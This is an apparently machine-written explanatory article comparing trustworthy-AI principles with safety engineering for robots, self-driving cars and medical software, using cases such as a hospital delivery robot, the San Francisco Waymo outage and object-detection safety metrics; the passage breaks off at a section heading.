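# Applying AI trustworthiness concepts to robots, vehicles and medical devices

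## Trustworthy AI and safety engineering

Trustworthy AI is a set of principles, tests and guidance for judging whether people have good reason to rely on an AI system. Its best-known concepts are accuracy, robustness, fairness, transparency and human oversight. Researchers and policymakers developed these concepts mostly on software that outputs predictions or text, such as credit scores, photo labels and answers to questions. Safety engineers try to keep machines from injuring people. Their field is older and developed around factories, railways, aircraft and chemical plants. Both fields apply when an AI system moves a robot, drives a vehicle or guides medical care.

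*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets justified expectations, such as those for safety, fairness and accountability. *Embodied AI* is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine. A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. Some systems are both embodied and safety-critical, but a robot vacuum cleaner is embodied and rarely hurts anyone. A program that recommends drug doses is safety-critical even without a body, because a wrong dose could kill a patient.

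### The lists of principles

Most discussions of trustworthy AI are based on a few official lists. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published one of these in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In July 2020 it added a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI.

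The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024. They now have 47 adherents. The five principles, which are broader than the European requirements, are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD's definition of an AI system covers outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", so it has included robots and vehicles from the start.

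In the United States, the main reference is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first, which NIST treats as the base for the others, is that a system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job and continues to do it. The other six are safety, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, explainability with interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST warns that these characteristics can conflict, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

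Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still current, but NIST is revising it. NIST notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the wording on fairness may well change. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a companion profile for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its overview of the framework.

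The lists agree on most of the concepts and disagree about where to file them.

| Concept | European Commission | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of technical robustness and safety | No heading of its own | Valid and reliable |
| Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
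| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Part of robustness, security and safety | Part of safe |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

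The position of human oversight varies most between frameworks. The European group put it first. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* includes it in the robustness principle, as a need for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. NIST mentions it under safety, as the ability to shut a system down or intervene.

*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from RAi UK, Britain's national programme for responsible AI, reports broad agreement across jurisdictions on the principles of trustworthy AI. But it finds the concepts vague, hard to measure and open to different interpretations, especially in regulated sectors such as healthcare.

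### How developers measure the principles in software

Some measures are nevertheless standard. For example, a hospital delivery robot, which carries medicines, samples and meals between departments, has a person detector, a model that classifies whether a camera image contains a person. Developers usually test such a model by collecting images that were not used in training, having people label them, and counting how often the model's output matches the labels.

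Suppose the test set holds 1,000 images, 200 of which show a person. The detector misses 10 of those 200 people and raises a false alarm on 40 of the 800 empty scenes. Its accuracy, the share of right answers, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Its false negative rate (10/200) and false positive rate (40/800) are both 5%. NIST asks developers to pair these figures with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use.

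To assess fairness, the developer splits the same results by group. If 40 of the 200 people use wheelchairs and account for 6 of the 10 misses, the detector misses 15% of wheelchair users and 2.5% of everyone else (4 out of 160). Other measures compare false alarms between groups, or the share of yes answers each group receives. A model usually cannot equalise all of these measures at once when the groups differ in how often the true answer is yes.

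Robustness tests change the input and check whether the answer stays the same. The tester may blur the images, darken them or add noise, and report how far accuracy drops. A stricter test searches for the worst small change. A model *f* is robust at an image *x*, up to size *ε*, if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every pixel change *δ* no larger than *ε*. This definition is narrower than the one in NIST's framework, which borrows from an international standard and defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances".

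Transparency usually means documentation plus *post-hoc explanation*, which estimates which parts of the input mattered after the model has given its answer. A simple method covers one patch of the image at a time, records how much the detector's score falls, and plots the results as a heat map. If the score barely changes when a person's legs are covered but collapses when the handrail behind them is covered, the developer has found that the model relies too heavily on the background.

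Oversight and accountability seldom get a number at all. Organisations check them with questionnaires, records and audits, the European checklist among them.

Everything here except the last two starts from a model and a dataset. An evaluator holds the model fixed, collects inputs with known correct answers, and scores the model on them.

### Hazards, risk and dependability

Safety engineers start from what could go wrong. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a robot arm moving towards a person. *Harm* is injury, or damage to property or the environment. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Engineers sometimes multiply the two, but more often they place each hazard in a grid of likelihood and severity classes. For example, a delivery robot may often bump someone's shin at walking pace and leave a bruise, but only once in years knock over a frail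 patient and break their hip.

Safety engineering often begins before the machine exists. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each and decide whether it is tolerable. If it isn't, they change the design, add a protective function or restrict the use. Then they go through the list again, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a robot that halts for every obstacle may block a corridor that an emergency team needs. Engineers use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use.

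*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly. A laser scanner that cuts power to the robot's wheels when something comes too close is an example. Padding on the robot's corners also makes it safer, but it isn't functional safety because it helps without having to operate. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 0.3 metres before braking and another 0.5 metres while braking (speed squared divided by twice the deceleration), so the scanner has to trigger when the object is at least 0.8 metres away, plus a margin. Engineers must then show that the scanner, wiring and brakes will work nearly every time they are needed.

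All such claims hold only under stated conditions. The *operating domain* is the set of places, weather, speeds and users that designers intend a system to handle. The car industry calls it the operational design domain, and RAi UK credit the concept with much of the progress in assessing older kinds of machine learning. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight below a certain speed, while the delivery robot's might be level indoor corridors on five named floors, excluding intensive care.

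Computing's branch of this tradition is called dependability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the standard account and builds on committee work that began in 1980. It defines dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Its second definition supplies the criterion that a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, reliability is continuity of correct service, safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is the ability to be repaired and modified. One reason to keep these attributes separate is that a system can be safe without being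 useful, like a delivery robot that never leaves its charging dock.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A *fault* is a cause, such as a defect in the mapping software. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to failure, such as a map in memory that omits a person. A *failure* occurs when the service itself goes wrong, such as when the robot doesn't stop for that person. Many errors never cause a failure. A system can also fail while meeting its specification if the specification described the job badly. For example, a robot may park as specified but block a fire door.

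Avižienis and colleagues draw a boundary around the system and call everything outside it the environment, including other machines, people and "the physical world with its natural phenomena". They then look at how the service crosses that boundary, so what counts as the system matters a great deal in their account. They had already listed trustworthiness among recent concepts similar to dependability, and they were impatient with new names for old ideas.

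People in each field know about the other. NIST advises AI developers to learn from safety practice in transport and healthcare. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026) reports on a panel of automotive and robotics specialists who thought hazard analysis was still highly relevant to systems that learn, provided that engineers extend it to cover training data, probabilistic behaviour and drift in performance.

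### Sensing, deciding and acting

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, adopts the international standard definition of a robot as a mechanism with powered movement that is programmable in two or more axes and has some degree of autonomy. It does its task based on its current state and what it senses. A robot in this sense doesn't necessarily use AI. Neither a chatbot nor a 3D printer that follows preset instructions regardless of its surroundings meets the definition.

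An AI-driven robot or vehicle works in a loop. Perception software turns readings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into an estimate of the scene, such as where a wall is and which way a person is walking. Planning software picks a path, and control software turns the path into commands for motors, steering or brakes. The machine moves, the scene changes, and the sensors take new readings, typically many times a second. Li and colleagues add monitoring for faults and degraded performance throughout this process.

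Many newer systems replace some or all of the hand-built steps between sensor and motor with a learned function, called a *policy*, that turns what the machine senses into its next action. The policy *π* takes the observation *o*ₜ at time *t* and returns an action, *a*ₜ = *π*(*o*ₜ). The action helps determine the next observation, *o*ₜ₊₁, and this feedback is a large part of why trustworthiness concepts change when applied to physical machines. Li and colleagues see industry moving towards such end-to-end designs, which compute more efficiently but need more testing after development because engineers find them harder to interpret.

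A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that also takes instructions in words. It receives camera images and a sentence such as "put the blue tray on the lower shelf", and outputs robot movements. Developers commonly start with a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often under human remote control. The output is typically a short list of numbers that specify how far to move the gripper in each of three directions, how far to rotate it, and whether to open or close it. The robot carries out the movement, takes new images and runs the model again.

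Few working robots are this flexible so far. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million and describe most deployed robots as machines that repeat one job, such as spraying cars or assembling circuit boards. Humanoid robots are far rarer, but shipments are growing fast, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026. Self-driving taxis already carry passengers in big cities.

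### When software is a medical device

American and European law both treat a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical use, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, and if it doesn't work mainly as a drug does. Software can meet that test by itself. Regulators call a program "software as a medical device" if it serves a medical purpose without being part of medical hardware, as with a program that examines brain scans for signs of bleeding. But the code inside an infusion pump counts as part of the pump.

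The basic test for whether software is a medical device doesn't depend on the technique it uses. A simple formula for insulin doses can be a medical device, while a very capable language model that drafts appointment letters normally isn't. Lawmakers have also made exceptions, notably in the United States for some software that supports a clinician's decision and lets the clinician check the basis for its advice. Many medical AI systems only produce a score or recommendation, which a doctor or nurse then acts on, so a person is part of the loop of sensing, deciding and acting.

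### Two sets of questions about one robot

The delivery robot normally falls outside the medical device rules, because carrying medicines is transport rather than treatment, but it can still hurt people. In a hospital corridor, it moves among patients with drip stands, visitors looking at their phones, and staff in a hurry. Araiza-Illan and colleagues make a similar point about a pizza delivery robot on a pavement, which shares the space with people pushing pushchairs, unaccompanied children and people with limited mobility, none of whom are its customers.

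Someone with a background in trustworthy AI would probably start with the person detector. They would ask how accurate it is on images from this hospital, whether it misses some groups more than others, and whether it stays accurate in dim light at night. They would also ask whether anyone can find out why the robot stopped when the reason isn't obvious, what happens to the video of patients in their nightclothes, and who answers for a mistake.

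A safety engineer would walk the robot's route to look for hazards. The lift has a raised threshold that could tip the cabinet, and a ramp lengthens the braking distance. The robot might also deliver the wrong medicine, or deliver the right one too late, and neither failure has much to do with detecting people. For each hazard, the engineer would ask how bad the harm could be, what protects the patient, and what the robot does if that protection fails.

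A trustworthy-AI researcher and a safety engineer would both be concerned that the detector missed 6 of 40 wheelchair users. The researcher would compare that 15% miss rate with the 2.5% rate for everyone else and look for the cause in the training images. The engineer would ask whether the laser scanner stops the wheels anyway, and at what height it scans, because a beam that hits a standing person's shins may pass under a wheelchair's footrest.

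## What changes when an AI system acts on the physical world

A standard test of the delivery robot's person detector uses images collected beforehand. The model's answer to one image has no effect on the next, every miss counts the same, and a correct answer counts however long it takes. None of these assumptions holds once the detector helps steer a robot down a corridor. Some researchers therefore argue that methods for testing prediction software may not transfer to machines. Their argument has five premises, each of which contradicts an assumption behind the standard test.

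### Actions change the next input

A robot's inputs depend on its policy, because every movement changes what its sensors pick up next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical AI* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mobile robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. The robot's software then places an obstacle farther from the planned path than it really is, so the planner picks a route with too little clearance. As the robot turns to follow this route, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and the robot loses the image that might have corrected the mistake.

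A detector's score on individual images is a poor guide to how it will perform over a whole journey. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people and takes ten images as the robot approaches someone. If the misses were independent, it would miss the person in all ten images about once in ten trillion approaches. But consecutive images share the same lighting, angle and calibration, so one miss makes the next more likely. On the other hand, a robot that slows down and looks again from another angle may recover from a miss that a dataset test would count as final. To measure these effects, the developer has to test the detector and the robot's movements together.

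### Some harm cannot be undone

When an AI system acts on the physical world, its mistakes can cause injuries that a company cannot undo the way it can correct a wrong photo label. Yang and colleagues cite a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed still. The operator paid a multi-million-dollar settlement.

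Plain accuracy gives an error that causes permanent harm the same weight as a needless stop at an empty crossing. The risk of permanent harm also limits how developers can learn, because they can't let a car hit people to find out when it would. Yang and colleagues want more monitoring and containment while the machine is running, and less reliance on reviews afterwards. Most robot errors, such as dropping a tray, are still recoverable.

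### The same command has different effects

The delivery robot needs 0.8 metres to stop on a dry floor, including 0.5 metres of braking. If a wet floor halves its deceleration, the braking distance doubles to 1 metre and the total rises to 1.3 metres, even though the software and the stop command are the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the company Xspark AI and four universities, calls this the action-consequence gap. Because of this gap, nobody can judge from a command alone whether it is safe.

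In a video that its owner, Cix Liv, posted online, a Unitree H1 humanoid robot, which weighs 47 kilograms and is about as tall as an adult, thrashed its limbs violently. Liv later blamed human error, according to VnExpress in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. The team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a policy presumably keeps the robot balanced by pushing against the floor, which is impossible in the air. New Atlas describes another clip of a thrashing H1, this one tethered to a stand by its head, but the manufacturer had not confirmed that the tether was the cause. Liv's account is better evidence, but it is only the owner's explanation of a single incident.

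### A correct command can arrive too late

Programmers have long known that a program can fail if a condition changes after the program checks it but before the program relies on it. Yang and colleagues describe the physical version, in which a robot correctly observes that a corridor is clear and sets off, and then a person steps into the corridor. At 1 metre per second, every extra half second between observing and acting reduces the clearance by half a metre.

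Delays caused trouble on a much larger scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but a car may also request confirmation from remote staff. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the replies. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. The remote staff's answers may well have been correct, but many came too late to keep the streets clear.

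Crews had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Araiza-Illan and colleagues had pointed out that a robot still affects the space around it after someone switches it off. People can uninstall an app, but a stopped car still blocks the road, which is one reason stopping isn't always safe.

### Parts that pass their tests can fail together

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the driving software could evidently handle them. The remote assistance was designed for occasional requests, and problems arose when a large fleet needed help at the same time. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) adds that some robotaxis were blocking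 others. Staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because one car may have to move before another can. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem, however many times the company repeated the test.

Backup parts can fail together. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 1,000 trips. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million trips. But if the sensors share a power supply that fails once in 10,000 trips, the robot loses both at least 100 times as often. Yang and colleagues name shared clocks, calibration and processing as other weak points. They also warn that a planner and a safety monitor can both accept an unsafe movement if they use the same wrong position estimate.

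The five premises support only the conclusion that a good score on a fixed dataset isn't enough to show that a machine is safe. The score may still be useful, because a detector that misses people in still images will probably miss them in a corridor too.

### Which concepts stay, change or appear

Two surveys from 2026 try to turn this argument into a framework. Yang and colleagues present the governance of physical AI as an extension of ordinary AI governance. Their table has 24 elements, of which 2 apply unchanged, 17 need a new definition and 5 have no counterpart in digital AI. In a separate example about self-driving cars, they treat data minimisation (collecting and keeping no more data than necessary) as largely unchanged.

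| Element | Classification | What it involves on a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset security | Retained | Protecting training data from theft and tampering, as before |
| Software auditability | Retained | Letting auditors inspect the code and its history, as before |
| Data minimisation | Retained | Limiting what the machine logs and transmits, as before |
| Explainability | Reformulated | Explaining a movement made in real time from sensor readings, as well as a model's output |
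| Responsibility | Reformulated | Settling who is liable for injury and damage to property |
| Privacy | Reformulated | Protecting bystanders and personal space as well as stored data |
| Distribution shift | Reformulated | Including changes in friction, load and wear |
| Physical safety | New | Limiting speed, force and the area in which the machine moves |
| Cyber-physical security | New | Preventing an attacker from causing dangerous movement |
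| Hardware state disclosure | New | Reporting conditions such as a worn brake or a misaligned camera |
| Hardware auditability | New | Letting auditors inspect the machine itself |

The sorting is sensible, but the totals aren't very meaningful because they depend on how elements are split or merged. "New" also means new to AI governance, since safety engineers were limiting the speed and force of machines long before anyone trained a control policy. One of the five additions, material circularity, covers the reuse and recycling of hardware. It's hard to see why this has no counterpart in digital AI, since data centres have servers that wear out.

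*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* defines trustworthiness as *sustained safe success*, which means that a system reliably completes its intended tasks while keeping risks within acceptable bounds, and continues to do so as the system and its surroundings change. Capability and safety are both necessary, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. A delivery robot that finishes nearly every trip but occasionally knocks someone over fails the definition, and so does one that never leaves its dock. The usual task-completion rate doesn't distinguish safe deliveries from dangerous ones, so benchmarks that report only completion can mislead.

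The survey treats trustworthiness as a property of a deployed system, never of a model alone. A claim that a system is trustworthy covers a particular machine, set of tasks, environment and division of authority between people and software, and is only as strong as the evidence for it. The survey divides the work into four layers: the model, which proposes actions; the rest of the machine, which carries out and limits them; evidence, which has to justify claims about the resulting system; and monitoring and controlled updates, which have to keep those claims valid in use. It also proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for grading such claims.

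Suppose a hospital fits its delivery robot with a heavier cabinet. The model and its test scores stay the same, but the robot may now need more room to stop, so the old safety claim no longer covers it. Likewise, a manufacturer that uses the same vision-language-action model in two different robots has to support a separate safety claim for each.

Much of this will be familiar to safety engineers, since Avižienis and colleagues defined dependability at the boundary between a system and its environment in 2004. The new definition is useful mainly because it gives AI developers something specific to measure in place of task completion. It is less helpful on fairness, which it doesn't mention by name. The person detector's higher miss rate for wheelchair users would count under the definition if it raised their risk above the acceptable bound, but the survey sets no universal bound, so someone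 still has to choose one for each use.

Both works are surveys with conceptual proposals, and neither shows that teams that adopt its framework build safer machines. Several of their most instructive cases, including the shifted camera mount, are hypothetical.

### Software has some of these problems too

Many AI systems without bodies also act in loops. A computer-use agent, which operates a computer on someone's behalf, looks at a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke and receives a new screenshot showing the result. It can delete the only copy of a file or send money to a fraudster. A delete command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the folder. Yang and colleagues concede part of this objection, noting that stale observations and shared faulty components have well-known counterparts in distributed and real-time computing.

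Later in their survey, Yang and colleagues name three fundamental differences between physical and traditional AI: failures have immediate real-world effects, the systems usually work alongside people, and they are harder to bound and can fail in unforeseen ways. Only the immediate effects seem distinctive, because people also work alongside chatbots and language models also fail in many ways nobody predicted.

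Lasting harm doesn't require a loop either. If a welfare agency stops a family's payments because its software wrongly flagged them for fraud, the family may lose their home before anyone hears their appeal. A business may have to close if it is refused a loan. These decisions do usually leave more time for a person to review them than a braking decision does.

Medical software that only advises is another difficult case for a strict divide between advising and acting. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations but doesn't move them. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. Reuters investigated the system in a report that appeared in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury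 in the roughly three years before the change, and received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

These reports don't show that the AI caused the injuries, and the FDA doesn't intend them to establish causes. Nobody can calculate injury rates from them without knowing the number of operations in each period. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. But the case shows how advice can have physical effects within moments, because a surgeon working close to a major artery has little chance to double-check a position on a screen. Reuters also describes a complaint that Sonio Detect, a program that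 labels prenatal ultrasound images, had mislabelled fetal body parts. The complaint mentions no harm to a patient, and a clinician can usually look at a still image again.

### General-purpose models that move robots

Digital and physical AI have also become harder to separate because the same models now do both kinds of work. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to control robot arms. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text and outputs where the gripper should go next. Ordinary control software then moves the joints. The researchers deliberately copied this loop from computer-use agents, replacing the click with a gripper position.

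The model trained entirely in simulation. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, close to the 80.6% that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra reached at its highest effort setting. On a real two-armed robot, the trained model completed 60% of 30 trials of picking up objects and lining up blocks, while the untrained model completed none. The trained model showed no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision. An evaluator can no longer tell from the model alone whether its errors will occur in software or in the physical world.

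The experiment also shows what a shared loop leaves out. The training reward was 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't, so a clumsy success received the same reward as a careful one. The reward therefore didn't measure the "safe" part of sustained safe success. The robot also finishes each movement, or gets stuck, before the model receives its next observation. This works on a tabletop where nothing else moves, but in a hospital corridor people would keep walking while the model computed its next action.

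### Where the line falls

Some governance proposals already treat software agents and machines together. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which sets out who or what may make which decisions in an organisation, applies the same rules to software and hardware. It notes that Singapore has extended its guidance on AI agents to agents that control devices, which should have minimal permissions and need human approval at set points. *Physical AI* (2026) ties requirements to a system's authority and potential physical effects, so a floor-cleaning robot would need far less scrutiny than a surgical one.

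Embodiment is therefore a poor dividing line, especially since TruDi can contribute to serious harm without moving anything. Acting in a loop isn't a sufficient criterion on its own either, because a chess program also does that. Severity doesn't work either, because a welfare decision can ruin a life, yet a fixed set of past cases is still a reasonable place to start testing the software behind it.

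It makes sense to consider the severity of possible harm, feedback and physical form separately when deciding how to test an AI system. The severity of possible harm should determine how much evidence a developer needs. If the system acts in a loop, the evidence should include closed-loop tests, in which its actions change the situation it then has to handle. If it has a body, the developer also has to measure things that a software team can normally ignore, such as brakes, floors, loads and camera mounts.

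A body also makes those tests harder to run. Developers can often give a software agent an exact copy of the files it will work on, pause it halfway and restore a backup if it makes a mistake. They can't copy a hospital corridor exactly, and a simulated one will get some of the friction, lighting and human behaviour wrong. This is a difference of degree, since nobody can pause a live financial market either, but developers of physical systems have to gather more of their evidence where mistakes can hurt someone.

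## Accuracy and which errors matter

The delivery robot's person detector only had to decide whether an image contained a person. To steer around people and vehicles, a machine also has to locate them, so developers use models that draw a box around each object. A box can be partly right, and an error of the same size can be harmless on one side of an object but dangerous on the other.

### How developers score object detection

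An object detector takes camera images or laser scans and outputs boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a confidence. People have drawn the true boxes beforehand. To decide whether a predicted box counts as a hit, developers often compute its *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = |*D* ∩ *G*| / |*D* ∪ *G*|

Here *D* is the detected box and *G* is the true one. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual thresholds for counting a detection as correct.

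*Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and *recall* is the share of real objects that it finds. A developer who accepts boxes with lower confidence will usually gain recall and lose precision. *Average precision* (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision *P* against recall *R*:

AP = ∫₀¹ *P*(*R*) d*R*

*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the average of this figure over all types of object.

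Suppose a scene contains four cars and the detector outputs five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, they are two hits, a false alarm, a hit and a false alarm. Precision is 100% for the first two boxes. Accepting the first four boxes finds a third car but lowers precision to 75%, because one of the four is a false alarm. The detector never finds the fourth car, so its average precision is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The score would be the same whether the missed car was parked 60 metres away or about to cross the vehicle's path.

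Gamerdinger and colleagues built a case like this from a dataset of driving scenarios that includes crashes. A car approaches a junction, and the simulated detector misses the one vehicle on a collision course with it. Over 28 frames, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the researchers' own safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

Their score weights each object by its criticality multiplied by its severity. Criticality depends largely on the time to collision, and is close to 1 when a collision is one second away and close to 0 at four seconds. Severity estimates how badly a collision would hurt someone, based on speed, the type of road user and, for pedestrians, age. This weight is much like a safety engineer's definition of risk, applied to one object at a time.

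Gamerdinger and colleagues controlled the simulated detector's errors, so their example shows that a detector can get a good F1 score despite a deadly miss, but not how often this happens. They report that performance and safety scores agree in most scenarios.

### A truck that seems too far away

Even a detector that finds every object can put one in the wrong place. Suppose a truck occupies the road from 10 to 18 metres ahead. One detector places its box a metre too near, from 9 to 17 metres, and another places it a metre too far, from 11 to 19 metres. Each box shares 7 metres with the truck and together they cover 9, so both score 7/9, or 0.78, and count as hits even at the stricter threshold. But if the planning software receives the farther box, it will treat the metre between 10 and 11 as empty road, although the back of the truck is there. The nearer box only makes the car leave a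 little more room than it needs.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, propose a score that separates these two errors. It uses three points on the side of the object that faces the car: the closest point and the left and right corners. For each point *i*, they divide the true distance *g*ᵢ by the predicted distance *p*ᵢ, cap the result at 1, and then take the geometric mean:

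distance ratio = [min(1, *g*₁/*p*₁) × min(1, *g*₂/*p*₂) × min(1, *g*₃/*p*₃)]^(1/3)

(The paper prints "max", but only "min" fits its description, in which the ratio reaches 1 when no point of the box is too far away.) The nearer box gets the full score of 1. For the farther box, the closest point gives 10/11 and the corners give almost the same, so the ratio is about 0.91.

The researchers multiply this ratio by the share of the object's outline that the predicted box covers, as seen from the car. If the truck is straight ahead and the camera is higher than the truck's underside but lower than its roof, the farther box looks 10/11 as wide and as high as the truck. It covers about 83% of the outline, so its final score is 0.83 × 0.91, or about 0.75. The nearer box covers the whole outline and scores 1.

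A detector could do well on this score just by drawing every box too large and too close. The full measure therefore averages this score with the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure named after a public dataset of recorded drives. The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed, and it uses the distance between box centres, instead of overlap, to decide whether a detection counts as a hit. On its own, it wouldn't distinguish between the two truck boxes, because both centres are a metre off.

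In the group's closed-loop simulations, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for the nuScenes score and 0.925 for the combined safety-oriented score. (These are absolute values, so 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.)

Liao and colleagues also use a version of intersection over union that gives more weight to the nearer parts of an object. At a distance *ρ* from the car, the weight is (*ρ*_c/*ρ*)^*α*, where *ρ*_c is the distance to the object's centre and *α* sets how strongly nearness matters. With *α* = 2 and the truck treated as a line, the nearer box scores about 0.83 and the farther one about 0.71.

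This measure changed the results of a test in which roadside sensors shared their data with a car. Among detectors that used only laser scanners, adding the roadside data raised mean average precision, judged from the car's viewpoint, from 57.0% to 67.5%. With the weighted overlap, it rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The roadside data removed false alarms but tended to push boxes slightly away from the car. Detectors that also used cameras kept most of their gain under the weighted overlap.

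The weighted overlap can also serve as a training target. Liao and colleagues added it to the training of SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell by nearly 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the standard nuScenes score fell from 52.43% to 51.46%. A developer who selected models by the nuScenes score would have rejected the one with fewer collisions. However, the researchers measured collisions by checking planned paths against recorded traffic. No car, real or simulated, drove the paths, and the other road users couldn't react.

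### Evidence in favour of the standard scores

Average precision did much better in an earlier experiment. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into the same self-driving software and ran each on 36 busy urban routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They correlated the detection scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines route progress with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

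| Detection measure | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The last two rows are *planner-based* measures. To compute them, the researchers run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how far apart the two paths are. These measures predicted collisions less well than plain average precision, even though they ignore detection errors that don't change the path. One possible reason is that a path can change a lot in a harmless way, for instance when the car brakes early for an object that isn't there.

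The standard scores also took only about four minutes to compute, while testing one detector on all the routes took three days.

Some features of the experiment probably favoured the standard scores. The researchers computed them on the same drives in which they counted collisions, whereas a developer normally computes them on a dataset collected elsewhere. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and again at the end, so they weren't independent. Some were also presumably much weaker than others, which makes it easier to predict which will lead to more collisions. Schreier and colleagues also point out that they used only one planner, and another might depend on different details of the boxes.

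The two groups disagree about how badly average precision performs, but they agree on how to improve it. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, its correlation with collisions rose from 0.903 to 0.955. Its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighting favoured cautious cars that completed less of their routes.

Average precision is therefore reasonable for discarding poor detectors, and a distance-weighted score is better for choosing among the rest. Neither can show that a detector is safe enough, because a correlation only describes how detectors compare with one another. The correlation could be 0.9 even if all 16 detectors led to far too many crashes.

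### Matching a recorded path is not the same as driving well

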